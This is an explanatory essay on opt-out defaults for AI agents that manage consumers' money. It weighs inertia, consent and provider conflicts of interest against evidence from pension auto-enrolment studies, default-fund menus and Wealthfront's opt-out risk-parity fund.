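# Defaults, inertia and consent when people delegate financial decisions to AI

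## What it means to delegate money decisions to an AI by default

An AI agent is an AI system that gives a user advice and also acts for them, for example by moving money. In 2026, brokers and technology companies began offering such agents to ordinary customers. Customers rarely write the terms on which their agent works. The provider chooses most of them in advance as default settings, which apply until the customer changes them.

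A banking app might add an AI agent in a routine update. The agent monitors the customer's checking account, estimates the bills due over the next few weeks, keeps enough to cover them and moves the rest to savings. If a large bill arrives, it moves money back. The bank sends customers a notice, and they can turn the agent off in the settings. A customer who has $5,000 to spare and never opens the notice now has an AI managing that money.

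The app is invented, but JPMorgan Chase plans something similar. In *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders*, the bank's head, Dimon (2026), announced Smart Cash, a tool that will automatically move clients' money between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products. In a passage that Crane Data reprinted, he adds that AI will eventually help clients predict their cash needs and anticipate bills.

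A default is what happens if a person does nothing. The invented app is opt-out because the agent starts unless the customer refuses, whereas an opt-in agent would start only after the customer acted. Inertia means staying with the current arrangement even when another would suit the person better. A customer who studies the agent, likes it and leaves it on is not showing inertia, but the bank's records would look the same if they were. Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else. The mandate is the authority that goes with it, which covers the agent's goals, its limits and how long it may act. Someone who hires a human adviser would expect to discuss the mandate, but a delegation default sets all or part of it for a person who has said nothing.

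### Three layers of delegation default

Whether the agent acts at all is the most visible layer, and in the invented app it comes down to one switch.

An agent's permissions determine which accounts it can see, how much money it can move, and whether it must ask first. A customer can eagerly opt in to using an agent and still leave all of these settings at the provider's defaults. The threshold above which a purchase needs approval matters a great deal, because a customer who must approve anything over $20 is supervising the agent, whereas a $2,000 threshold means the customer mostly learns about purchases after they are made.

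The arrangement can change after it begins. The mandate may renew itself each year or lapse. The provider may widen the agent's powers, so that software that once moved cash into savings can now buy funds. The provider may also replace the model a customer was content with, while the agent's name and on/off switch stay the same. Even an unchanged model can perform worse over time. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes "model drift", in which products, fraud patterns and customer behaviour change around a model that performed well in testing. In all these cases, the provider usually decides in advance what the customer's silence will mean.

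### Five roles for the human

Mills sorts financial uses of AI by what is left for the person to do. The scale draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The examples in the table follow those in the review.

| The human's role | Division of work | Money example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs; the AI helps with a defined task | The AI summarises a product's terms or explains an account's features |
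| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | They compare savings products, and the person refines the search |
| Consultant | The AI leads; the person gives guidance and decides | The AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks about preferences |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions; the person authorises key steps | The AI prepares a transfer and waits for a yes |
| Observer | The AI acts continuously within preset limits; the person monitors | The AI makes the transfers and keeps a log for review |

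"Consultant" is the confusing label: the human is the one whom the AI consults.

Mills expects people to move along this scale in stages, starting with explanations, then comparisons, and only later letting an agent switch accounts or reallocate savings. The review treats the observer's role as rare in consumer finance. The invented app makes its customers observers on the first day, so they skip the stages in which they might have learned how good the agent is. A customer who never opened the notice is hardly an observer at all. Mills also assumes that observers, having given up the individual decisions, have at least set the limits, but under a delegation default the provider has set those too.

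### How many people want this

Mills found little existing evidence on whether consumers want to delegate, and so commissioned a survey. Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults with day-to-day bank accounts online between 21 and 29 April 2026. Such accounts are held by 98% of British adults, and Yonder used quotas to match account holders on age, region, housing tenure and other traits. Respondents read descriptions of three services and said how likely they would be to use each if it were available now. The share who would definitely or probably use the service was 36% for an AI that reviews their accounts and documents and makes recommendations, 30% for one that can also act but asks permission each time, and 20% for one that acts alone on preset instructions or goals.

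Americans seem to hold similar views. In a survey of more than 4,000 US adults described in Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, about a third were comfortable with an AI agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, but only 15% were comfortable with one applying for credit on their behalf.

Among Britons who already use AI, 28% would use the service that acts alone, and Mills infers that behaviour could shift quickly as the technology improves. That may be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it. People who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, richer and more trusting of AI than those who don't, so something other than familiarity may explain their willingness to use the service.

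The larger problem is that Yonder asked an opt-in question. The 20% are people who say they would take up an autonomous agent, but the figure doesn't show how many would switch one off if it were already running. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of a bank's customers would sign up for the savings agent and 80% would leave it on if the bank switched it on by default. With the agent on by default, an AI would then be moving the money of 60% of customers only because of the default.

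### What consumer agents could do by late 2026

In May 2026, the brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents. A customer describes a trading activity, such as rebalancing a portfolio after certain events or buying a stock at a given price, and relies on the agent to execute it (Fortune, 2026). The agents place trades without a manual trigger, though at launch they could trade only stocks (Quartz, 2026). Every trade sends a notification to the customer's phone, the app keeps a log, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents. The card has a monthly spending limit, and customers can choose to approve every transaction or only those above a certain amount (The Next Web, *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*). Public, another investment platform, also lets US customers connect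 their own agents.

In September, Meta launched Muse, a general-purpose agent for US adults that can fill in forms, negotiate, shop and try to lower a bill. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that Muse checks with the user before a purchase, shows an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and lets people choose which services it can access. A separate system, Sentinel, allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can also adjust how proactive Muse is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

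People have to sign up for these products, so they still opt in to having the agent act at all. The defaults apply after sign-up; for example, Axios notes that Meta may use people's queries to one of its models unless they turn that off.

Few people seem to have gone far in delegating money decisions to AI. A Robinhood vice president told Fortune that the company was aiming at early adopters. The chief executive of Charles Schwab, a broker that blocks outside agents, sees a daily count of the blocks and calls it "not many", according to *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026). *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the largest US banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. If the banks keep that restriction, the easiest agent for most people to have will probably be their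 own bank's, and the bank would be well placed to ship it already switched on.

### The argument against delegation by default

The worry about such agents comes down to four claims.

1. Most people will keep whatever delegation comes with the product.
2. Whoever sets the default has interests of its own.
3. Keeping the default is weak evidence of consent.
4. Few people will notice if the agent gets worse.

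Together, these claims imply that a mediocre or self-serving agent could manage many people's money for years. Inertia, conflicting interests and inattention are enough to produce this harm. The claim about consent is needed to rebut the natural reply that the customers agreed to it.

Most workers who are automatically enrolled in a pension by their employer stay enrolled, which suggests that people will also keep delegating to an AI by default. This might not hold for agents, because an agent that moves money every week is harder to overlook than a pension deduction, and many people dislike the idea. In Yonder's survey, 24% of respondents said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. However, Mills points out that an AI that stores what it learns about a user becomes harder to leave over time.

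The invented app shows how the provider's interests can differ from the customer's. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) contrasts accounts that pay 0.1% with others that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Suppose the bank's own savings account pays 3.3% and a rival's pays 5%, and the agent uses the bank's. A customer with $5,000 gains $160 a year over leaving the money in checking but misses another $85, and nothing has gone wrong that would prompt a complaint. Mills expects firms that control their own AI applications to have stronger incentives to steer customers towards their own products, and platforms to shape choices through rankings, defaults and commercial deals. Members of the public in the FCA's focus groups suspected much the same.

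A customer who approves of the agent, one who never saw the notice and one who keeps meaning to turn it off all leave it on. A contract may treat all three as having agreed, which lawyers call deemed consent, but the bank can't tell from their behaviour which of them actually did. Many would also be unsure what they had accepted. Only 40% of Yonder's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to recourse after acting on financial advice from a general-purpose AI service.

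The claim about noticing has the least data behind it so far. Mills argues plausibly, but without measuring it, that people who only approve or observe a transaction have less direct contact with it and so are less likely to spot poor treatment. Robinhood's notifications and Muse's audit trail are meant to keep poor treatment from going unnoticed, but how well they work depends on whether anyone reads them.

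### The case for it

People already lose money by leaving it idle, even with no agent involved. Customers of three US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America) keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, according to a Financial Times figure cited by PYMNTS. In Britain, around £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Mills adds that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and that 61% of those with at least £10,000 to invest keep three-quarters or more of it in cash.

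A defender of the savings agent can use each of the four claims to argue for it. Leaving cash idle at 0.1% is also a default, set by banks that profit from it. Customers have not consented to it any more fully than they would to the agent, and hardly any of them notice what it costs. If inertia is as strong as the critics believe, the best use of it is to make the default a useful one. The customer in the invented app is $160 a year better off even when the agent favours its own bank, and it seems odd to call that customer a victim because a perfect agent would have earned them $245.

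Mills thinks the most powerful benefit is that good outcomes would no longer depend on people being financially capable and constantly engaged. An agent could check an insurance policy at every renewal, compare it with the rest of the market and switch within limits the customer had set. It doesn't get bored or put the job off. An independent agent, which the customer chooses or builds instead of taking the bank's, might also filter out manipulative prompts and compare products evenly across providers. That would partly address the worry about the provider's interests.

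Banks appear to take the possibility seriously. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* puts the potential cost to the industry at tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would be interest gained by customers, though they might not keep all of it. Mills notes that if deposits move more readily, banks may have to rethink their pricing and how they fund their lending, so the 5% account may pay less once everyone's agents start using it.

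None of these benefits strictly requires an opt-out design, since people could sign up. But the review's concern is that the consumers with the most to gain may struggle to take that first step, in which case an opt-in agent would mainly serve people who were already managing well enough. This is the best argument for switching the agent on for everyone. However, the respondents in the same survey who saw no benefit in AI, or said nothing would persuade them to use it, were generally older and on lower incomes. Some of the people whom only an opt-out agent would reach have therefore already said they don't want to use AI.

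## Why people stay with a default: the evidence from automatic pension enrolment

Since the 1990s, some employers in the United States have used automatic enrolment, which places workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Britain, Italy, New Zealand, Poland and Turkey have since adopted it nationally, and a US law of 2022 requires it in most new workplace plans. An employee who joins this way is in much the same position as the customer in the invented app, because someone else started the arrangement, money moves regularly, and the employee can stop it. Economists have followed such employees for years, but AI agents that move money are too new for anyone to have done the same with their users.

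### One company changes its default

Much of this research goes back to one large US health care and insurance company, whose records Madrian and Shea (2000) used in *The Power of Suggestion*. Its staff could save in a 401(k), a workplace pension in which employees decide how much of their pay to put aside and how to invest it. Until April 1998, employees joined by form or phone, choosing a contribution rate between 1% and 15% of pay and dividing the money among the plan's funds. After that date, the company enrolled each new hire at 3% of pay and put the money into a money market fund, a low-risk fund that behaves much like a savings account. New hires could decline, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time. The choice of funds and the employer's match stayed the same. After an employee's first year, the company added 50 cents to each dollar they saved, up to 6% of pay.

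Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before automatic enrolment began with people hired in the year after, looking at each group when its members had worked at the company for 3 to 15 months. They found that 37% of the earlier group were saving in the plan, compared with 86% of the later group. The company had dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but earlier eligibility on its own changed participation by less than one percentage point. Almost all of the difference seems to come from the default.

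Participation rose most among the employees who had been least likely to sign up. Across pay bands, it ranged from 13% to 68% before automatic enrolment and from 80% to 95% afterwards. It rose from 22% to 81% among black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees.

The default also led some people to contribute less. Participants in the earlier group contributed an average of 7.4% of pay, compared with 4.4% in the later group. Part of that drop occurred because the new plan brought in many people at 3% who would otherwise have contributed nothing. If that explained the whole drop, about 53% of new hires would have been contributing 3%. In fact 65% were, so roughly one new hire in eight was probably at 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate, usually a higher one. With non-participants counted as zero, average contributions still rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

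### Denmark's passive savers

A worker who pays more into a pension might save less elsewhere. US pension records can't show whether this happens because they leave out the worker's other accounts. Danish tax records include them. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) used 41 million observations from these records in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* to see what people did when their pension contributions changed without any action on their part.

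People who change jobs provide one test, because some Danish employers pay more into pensions than others. In a 2012 draft of the study, Chetty and colleagues found that when someone moved to a firm that contributed one krone more, their total saving rose by over 0.85 krone, even when they could have offset the increase by cutting their own voluntary saving. The result was the same for people who had moved because of a mass layoff, so it can't be explained by keen savers seeking out generous employers. The effect also lasted for ten years after the move.

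A change in tax incentives had a very different effect. In 1999 the Danish government cut the subsidy for one type of pension for people in the top tax bracket. This gave them a reason to adjust their savings, but 83% of those already contributing changed nothing. Most of the rest stopped contributing to that type of pension and largely moved the money to other accounts. Chetty and colleagues estimate that about 85% of Danes are passive savers and that each krone the government spends on such subsidies raises total saving by about 0.01 kroner. Active savers tended to be older, to have more wealth relative to their income, or to have studied economics.

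Unlike people who can opt out, these savers couldn't refuse their employer's contribution, only offset it, and Chetty and colleagues think most didn't pay attention to it. The 85% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would keep an AI agent that they noticed and disliked. The offset may also be larger than the draft suggests, because a later review by other economists cites the published study for an offset of 30% when pension saving is compulsory.

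### Four reasons for staying

Leaving a default takes effort, if only the effort of working out what to do instead. People may intend to leave and keep putting it off. Some never notice that there is a decision to make. Others may take the default as advice from someone who knows more than they do.

Some employees seem to take a default fund as their company's recommendation. Madrian and Shea found evidence of this among employees hired before April 1998, who were never automatically enrolled and so had to choose a fund when they joined the plan. Those who joined after the company made a money market fund the default for new hires were much more likely to choose that fund than those who had joined earlier. Inertia can't explain the difference, because none of these employees had a default to stay with.

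Procrastination needs more explanation, since it is odd to keep postponing a task that is clearly worth doing. The usual explanation is present bias, which means giving immediate drawbacks and benefits extra weight over all later ones. Suppose leaving a default takes effort today that a person would pay £40 to avoid, and brings £10 a month from then on. Suppose also that the person counts everything later at half its value.

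- Acting now costs 40.
- Waiting a month seems to cost 0.5 × (40 + 10) = 25, because the effort and the lost £10 both lie in the future.

The person waits. Next month the effort is again immediate, so the comparison is again 40 against 25 and the person waits again. After a year they have lost £120 to avoid a £40 chore, without ever deciding to keep the default. Someone with no present bias gives later effort and losses a weight of 1, compares 40 with 50, and acts at once.

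The delay goes on indefinitely only if the person is what economists call naive, meaning that they wrongly expect to act next month. A person who foresaw their own delays would realise that "next month" might mean never. Waiting *k* months seems to cost 0.5 × (40 + 10*k*), which reaches 40 when *k* is four, so this person would accept a few months' delay but no more.

The size of the chore also matters. With a weight of 0.5, the person puts off any chore whose effort, valued in pounds, exceeds one month's gain. If the effort falls from £40 to £8, the comparison becomes £8 against £9, so the person acts immediately.

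Madrian and Shea's data show signs of this kind of delay. In the first month, 92% of participants hired under automatic enrolment had both the default contribution rate and the default fund. After 15 months, 57% still did. People gradually moved to something they preferred, although they could have done so from the start.

About 15% of new hires opted out of the plan altogether, nearly all in the first month, and participation then stayed flat. Madrian and Shea infer that few of the remaining employees wanted to leave, because the decision was simple and procrastinators would have left gradually. That is plausible, but flat participation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a naive procrastinator like the one above never leaves and would look the same in the company's records as someone who was happy to save.

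### An experiment in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They worked with Roshan, then Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which already paid its staff through their phones. Roshan gave 949 employees a new savings account funded directly from their salaries. A lottery set the initial contribution at 5% of salary for half of them and at zero for the rest. A second lottery decided whether the company would add nothing, 25% or 50% to any savings an employee left untouched for six months. Everyone could change their contribution to any rate from zero to 10% by visiting, calling, emailing or texting the human resources department.

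Two months later, 68% of the employees who started at 5% were contributing, against 28% of those who started at zero. Among employees with no match, the figures were 48% and 1%. Roshan would have had to offer a match of about 50% to raise participation as much as the default did. Even with a 50% match, 39% of the employees who started at zero were still contributing nothing.

The lottery ruled out the explanation that employees stayed with the default because they took it as advice. They knew that chance had set their rate, and few treated 5% as a recommendation. Only 6 of 472 actively chose it, while most people who opted in chose the 10% maximum. A default can therefore have a large effect without being taken as advice, although advice can still matter elsewhere, as the employees who copied the American company's default fund suggest.

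Carrying out a switch also took little effort, since a text message was enough. In a survey midway through the experiment, 87% of employees said they fully understood the account, but only a little over 70% knew they could change their rate by calling human resources. Some of the effect may therefore be due to employees not knowing how to leave.

Blumenstock and colleagues tested for inattention by checking whether people switched when something drew their attention to the account. They also offered some employees a consultation with a member of the human resources staff, who answered questions, worked out what the employee would have under different rates and offered to make a change on the spot.

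| What employees experienced | Employees | Changed their rate that day or the next |
|---|---|---|
| First payday, when the deduction appeared | 943 | 2.3% |
| A phone survey about their finances | 441 | 0.7% |
| A text giving their current rate and the number to call | 224 | 2.7% |
| The offer of a consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

Reminders had very little effect. The consultation had more, and 47 of the 54 people who switched after it had asked for help with the calculations. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the mental work of deciding how much to save, made worse by present bias. The help with calculations is a promising explanation, but employees chose whether to ask for it, and those who asked may already have been more inclined to switch.

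The evidence on present bias points the same way but is fairly modest. Blumenstock and colleagues estimated each employee's bias from choices between earlier and later payments. An employee at the ninetieth percentile, among the least biased, was 9 percentage points less likely to still be at the default than one at the tenth percentile, among the most biased, with a weight of 0.67. That weight is milder than the 0.5 in the example above but would produce the same delay, since 0.67 × 50 is 33.5, which is less than the cost of 40 for acting now. In another test, 73% of employees accepted an immediate consultation and 79% accepted one for the following week. Procrastination predicts a gap in this direction, but this one could easily be due to chance.

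About half of the employees never changed their rate during the six months, but inertia doesn't explain every case. When Blumenstock and colleagues asked people why they had kept their rate, common answers included that they couldn't save, didn't want to take part or were satisfied with it.

The default also seems to have changed what people wanted. When the trial ended, Roshan withdrew the matches and asked employees whether they wanted to keep saving. 45% of them said yes, and those who had started at 5% were 10 percentage points more likely to say yes than those who had started at zero. Some had apparently learned that they could afford to save. A customer who keeps an AI agent after six months may likewise have come to value it, even if the bank switched it on without asking.

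### Putting a price on leaving

Economists sometimes express inertia as an opt-out cost, which is the monetary value of the time, effort or discomfort of leaving a default. An employee who earns $40,000 and could get a 50% match on the first 6% of pay gives up $1,200 a year by contributing nothing. If that employee is behaving rationally, leaving the default must feel as bad as losing $1,200. Estimates of opt-out costs vary widely. Earlier researchers who reasoned this way arrived at one to several thousand dollars, which seems high for filling in a form.

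Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, estimates the cost at only about $250, using a model of how people save and spend over their whole lives, fitted to the behaviour of workers in US pension plans. The estimate is so much smaller because a worker who contributes nothing this year can contribute more in later years, so a year's delay costs far less than $1,200 (Choukhmane, 2019, an earlier draft). In that draft, the typical employee who had to sign up had contributed as much after three years as the typical employee enrolled automatically.

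The $250 estimate covers everything that makes people stay, including the mental work that mattered in Afghanistan, not just the unpleasantness of the paperwork. It also depends on what the economist assumes about the person. For example, the procrastinator who faces £40 of effort has lost £360 after three years at the default. An economist who assumed no present bias would conclude that leaving must cost them at least £360, even though the effort is still equivalent to only £40. An opt-out cost is therefore more useful for predicting how long people will stay than for explaining why they do.

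### How much more people save in the end

Most early studies measured saving at a single employer, within a year or so of hiring. Longer studies find much smaller gains. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine US companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (in which an employee's contribution rate rises each year unless they object) or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after each change with about 56,000 hired in the year before, and estimated how much each policy would raise saving if it applied in every job a person held.

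Automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year. In Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, some of the same economists show how the estimate shrinks at the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment by itself:

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain, as a share of pay |
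|---|---|
| The first year in the job only | 2.2% |
| The first five years, as employees who had to sign up catch up | 1.8% |
| Employer contributions lost by people who leave early | 1.5% |
| Withdrawals, including those on leaving | 0.6% |

Employees lose some of their employer's matching contributions because many companies let them keep the match only after a certain time in the job, often several years. Withdrawals reduce savings the most. People who left these companies cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Employees enrolled by default were more likely to leave with small balances, which are especially likely to be cashed out because, at the time, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque without asking.

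Automatic escalation did less than its early supporters had hoped. Previous research had suggested that about 85% of people would accept the yearly contribution increases. Across 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43% had the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. In their December 2024 draft, they estimated the gain from escalation at 0.2% of income, down from the 0.3% they had reported in August. When they used the higher acceptance rates of other plans, around 60%, and deliberately generous assumptions, the gain rose to 0.9%.

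All these numbers rest on a small sample and on the assumption that people repeat the same behaviour in each new job. Choukhmane's data suggest that they may not. When British workers had to sign up for the pension at a new job, those whose last employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join than colleagues from employers without automatic enrolment. This conflicts with the Afghan finding that starting people on saving makes them keener to save. But Roshan asked its staff directly whether they wanted to continue with an account they already had, whereas the British workers had to join a new plan on their own initiative.

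The small average increase is also unevenly spread. Using records from over 100 US plans and a panel of British workers, Choukhmane finds that automatic enrolment raises average saving only modestly after 36 months but markedly reduces inequality between savers. Many people would catch up on their own without it, so the lasting increase is mainly among those who would otherwise have saved little. This doesn't establish that they are better off, since some of them may need the money sooner.

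### Does automatic saving lead to borrowing?

Someone whose take-home pay falls by 3% may spend less or borrow to make up the difference. Beshears and colleagues summarise two studies that link pension records with credit records to find out which happens.

The first study followed civilian employees of the US Army after the government began enrolling new hires at 3% of pay. After four years, automatic enrolment had raised their total contributions by 4.1% of a year's salary. The economists found no statistically significant change in credit scores or in most kinds of debt. They found weak evidence of larger balances on foreclosed mortgages, but they tested so many outcomes that this could well be a coincidence.

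The second study used the introduction of automatic enrolment in Britain, where the government had randomly assigned starting dates to employers with fewer than 30 staff. Each month of automatic enrolment added between £32 and £38 to an employee's pension saving and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as credit cards and personal loans. Borrowing therefore offset roughly a fifth of the new saving. The results for the US Army are too imprecise to rule out an effect of this size, so the two studies' findings are compatible.

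The borrowing doesn't seem to have caused financial trouble. In Britain, average credit scores rose slightly and fewer people defaulted on loans. Employees also became more likely to have a mortgage, by 0.6 percentage points a year, which adds a house as well as a debt.

### What carries over to AI agents

The basic finding probably carries over to customers whose bank switches on a savings agent. They face the same kind of decision, with the same temptation to put it off. Defaults have changed what people do with their money at a US insurance company, at an Afghan phone operator and across Denmark, and there is little reason to think bank customers would respond differently.

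Leaving an agent could be easier than leaving a pension. A user might only have to type "stop moving my money", and the example with the £8 chore shows how much a small reduction in effort can matter. But Roshan's employees could change their savings rate with a text message, and about half never did. Their main difficulty was deciding what rate they wanted. The customer in the invented app would have to compare the agent's results with what other accounts pay to gain an extra $85 a year from the rival bank. If that decision feels as costly as changing a pension contribution, at $250, switching would take nearly three years to pay off.

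An AI agent could do the comparison itself. Like Roshan's consultant, it could explain what the customer would earn under each option and make the change immediately, and it could do this for every customer at almost no cost. But a bank that supplies the agent has a reason to make the comparison less thorough, especially when the customer's best option is to leave the bank.

People may also be more likely to take a default as advice when it comes with an AI agent than they were in Afghanistan, where Roshan's employees knew that a lottery had picked their rate. Bank customers will assume that someone chose the agent's settings for a reason. Many may take a $2,000 approval threshold as the bank's view of what is safe, just as the American employees seem to have taken the money market fund as their company's view of how to invest.

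The most important difference is that an agent's default can change from day to day. A pension contribution of 3% stays at 3% until someone alters it, so an employee can spend a year considering the same default. A customer who has carefully judged a bank's agent has to start again each time the bank changes the agent's model or powers. Frequent changes could prompt people to leave, as the yearly increases in pension contributions often did, but only if people notice them. Employees can see a contribution increase on their payslips, whereas a change in how an agent picks savings accounts might not appear anywhere a customer would look.

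A poor default for delegating financial decisions to AI could also last much longer than a poor pension default. People can keep the same bank account for decades, but each new job brings a new pension plan and often a new decision. In the plans run by Vanguard, a large US pension provider, about half of new employees leave their company within three years.

The findings on saving are harder to apply to AI agents. If an agent moves spare cash into an ordinary savings account, users can spend it without waiting to change jobs. They would still benefit from higher interest on money they already had, even if they saved no more than before. But an agent that sets money aside while its user runs up a credit card balance could leave them worse off, because card debt usually costs more than savings earn. A bank that judged its agent by growth in savings balances would miss this, as the British researchers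 would have if they had looked only at pensions.

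## Default investment funds and whose interests they serve

When a worker saves without choosing an investment, the money goes into the plan's default fund. At the insurance company that Madrian and Shea studied, this was a money market fund. Such a fund hardly ever falls in value, so employers get few complaints about it, but it suits a 25-year-old less well. If $1,000 earns 1% a year above inflation for 40 years, it grows to about $1,490 in today's money. In a mix of shares and bonds that earned 4% above inflation, it would grow to about $4,800.

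Many US employers have since switched to target-date funds, which move into safer investments as retirement nears. A worker who expects to retire around 2065 gets a 2065 fund, which might start with 90% of its money in shares and gradually replace many of them with bonds. *It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2015) found that pension plans offered more and more of these funds between 1998 and 2009, especially after a 2006 law that led to legal protection for employers who use them as defaults.

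Since the switch, a young worker who never chooses a fund owns mostly shares, rather than none. Both the expected return and the possible loss are higher. In 2008, many funds meant for people retiring in 2010 fell sharply because they still held a lot of shares. Bonds can lose money too. According to index figures in a prospectus from Wealthfront (2024), an online investment manager, global bonds lost 0.55% a year between January 2018 and the end of 2023, while shares in developed countries gained 7.99% a year.

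Small annual fees also add up to a large loss over 40 years. A target-date fund is usually a bundle of other funds, and the saver pays their fees as well as any charge on the bundle. An extra 0.5% a year would cut the $4,800 in the example to about $3,960. That is still far better than cash, so an employer who compared the new default only with the old one would be satisfied and might never ask about the $840 lost to the extra fee. The company that sells the bundle often owns all the funds in it, which gives the company a reason to keep them there.

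### Fund companies that help to write the menu

Most US employers hire an outside provider to hold the money in their 401(k) plan and keep the records. The provider also helps decide which funds employees can choose from. In about 76% of the plans that Pool and colleagues studied, the provider was connected to a fund company. Such a provider keeps the management fees on its own funds but gets only a share of the fees on other companies' funds. The law requires those who run a plan to act solely in the interest of its savers. The employer could insist on better funds, but it may pay less for administration if it lets the provider favour its own funds.

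To find out whether providers did so, Pool and colleagues collected the menus of 2,494 plans by hand from company filings for 1998 to 2009. Many funds appeared both on menus run by their own company and on menus run by a competitor, so the economists could compare how different providers treated the same fund. Differences in fund quality therefore couldn't explain the result.

Providers protected their own funds most when those funds were doing badly. Among funds whose returns over the previous three years were in the worst tenth for their type, plans dropped 25.5% a year if the fund belonged to another company and 13.7% if it belonged to the provider. In the best tenth, the rate was around 15% for both. The gap was similar when Pool and colleagues looked only at funds that appeared both on their own company's menus and on other providers' menus. When a plan dropped a fund, it added another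 from the same company in the same year 95.7% of the time if that company was the provider, and 43.2% of the time if it was not.

It is unlikely that providers kept their own struggling funds because they knew the funds would recover. Pool and colleagues studied funds that invest in US shares. The provider's own funds that had been in the worst tenth, but that plans kept, went on to earn 3.96% a year less than their risk and investment style would predict, or about $400 a year less on a $10,000 investment. Outside funds with similarly bad records did about three percentage points better.

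Savers could have protected themselves by moving their money, but few did. When money left a poor fund, it was mostly because the plan had dropped the fund. Investors outside these pension plans were withdrawing from the worst funds, so a fund company had good reason to value pension savers who stayed.

The damage varied across the providers' funds. On average, their own funds performed about as well as comparable investments and tended to charge less, partly because more of them tracked an index. From 2007 to 2009, after the new law and a series of lawsuits, providers largely stopped favouring their average funds but continued to protect their worst ones. Pool and colleagues couldn't see which fund was the default in each plan, so their evidence on default funds is indirect. Still, savers in a default fund are the least likely to leave it, so their money would help a provider support a bad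 fund.

### Wealthfront puts clients in its own fund

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, are the closest precedent for AI agents that invest. A client answers questions about goals and risk, and software buys and sells funds without the client approving each trade. The software mostly follows fixed rules, but the client has given it the same kind of authority an AI agent would have, and the provider can change how the software uses that authority.

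Wealthfront attracted about $10 billion by spreading clients' money across cheap funds run by other companies, for an annual fee of no more than 0.25%. It had criticised competitors for selling their own products, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy* (2018). In February 2018 it launched its own fund, which followed a hedge fund strategy called risk parity. This strategy spreads risk equally across shares, bonds and other assets. Since bonds are usually less risky, this means holding a lot of them and using derivatives to magnify the returns. Wealthfront expected the fund to have about $2.50 of investments for each dollar that clients put in.

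Wealthfront moved up to 20% of clients' holdings into a risk-parity fund by default if they had more than $100,000 in a taxable account, as Bloomberg's *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* (2019) describes. Clients had two weeks to log in and opt out.

In its launch announcement, Wealthfront told clients that the fund should improve their returns for the risk they took. It said the fund cost 0.50% a year and would raise the average cost of their investments by 0.08 percentage points. It compared the fee with those of similar funds for large investors, some of which charged more. Clients compared it with the average of 0.15% they were used to paying for the other funds in their portfolios, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Wealthfront Wants to Make Investing Complicated Again*. The 0.50% also excluded the cost of the fund's derivatives. Micah Hauptman of the Consumer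 Federation of America told InvestmentNews that the full cost could reach 1.25%.

The management fee went to a Wealthfront subsidiary. At the original fee rate, moving $20,000 of a client's money into the fund earned Wealthfront $100 a year. If the fund then rose by 10%, the client would gain $2,000, but Wealthfront's yearly fee would rise by only $10. Wealthfront therefore had a much stronger financial reason to get clients into the fund than to make it perform well, although it could still lose their business if they were unhappy.

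Many users complained on social media. Two months after launching the risk parity fund, Wealthfront halved its fee to 0.25% (Wealthfront, 2018). The company's chief executive, Andy Rachleff, maintained that it had communicated clearly but said it should have charged the lower fee from the start, according to Financial Planning's *Wealthfront cuts fees on risk parity fund after user backlash*.

The press release that announced the cut also warned in its small print that the fund was only for investors who understood derivatives, accepted a high degree of risk and would "actively monitor and manage their investments in the Fund". Anyone else "should not buy the Fund". This warning is hard to reconcile with an opt-out design, because the default put clients who missed the notice into the fund, and those clients were not monitoring it.

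By then the fund was already losing money. Zweig pointed out in *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own* that it fell by more than 9% in its first four months, while the software kept moving clients' money into it. From its launch to the end of 2023, the fund lost an average of 1.32% a year, while a plain mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds gained 4.77% a year before fees, according to the prospectus. A client who invested $20,000 at launch would have ended with about $18,500 in the fund, compared with about $26,400 in the plain mix.

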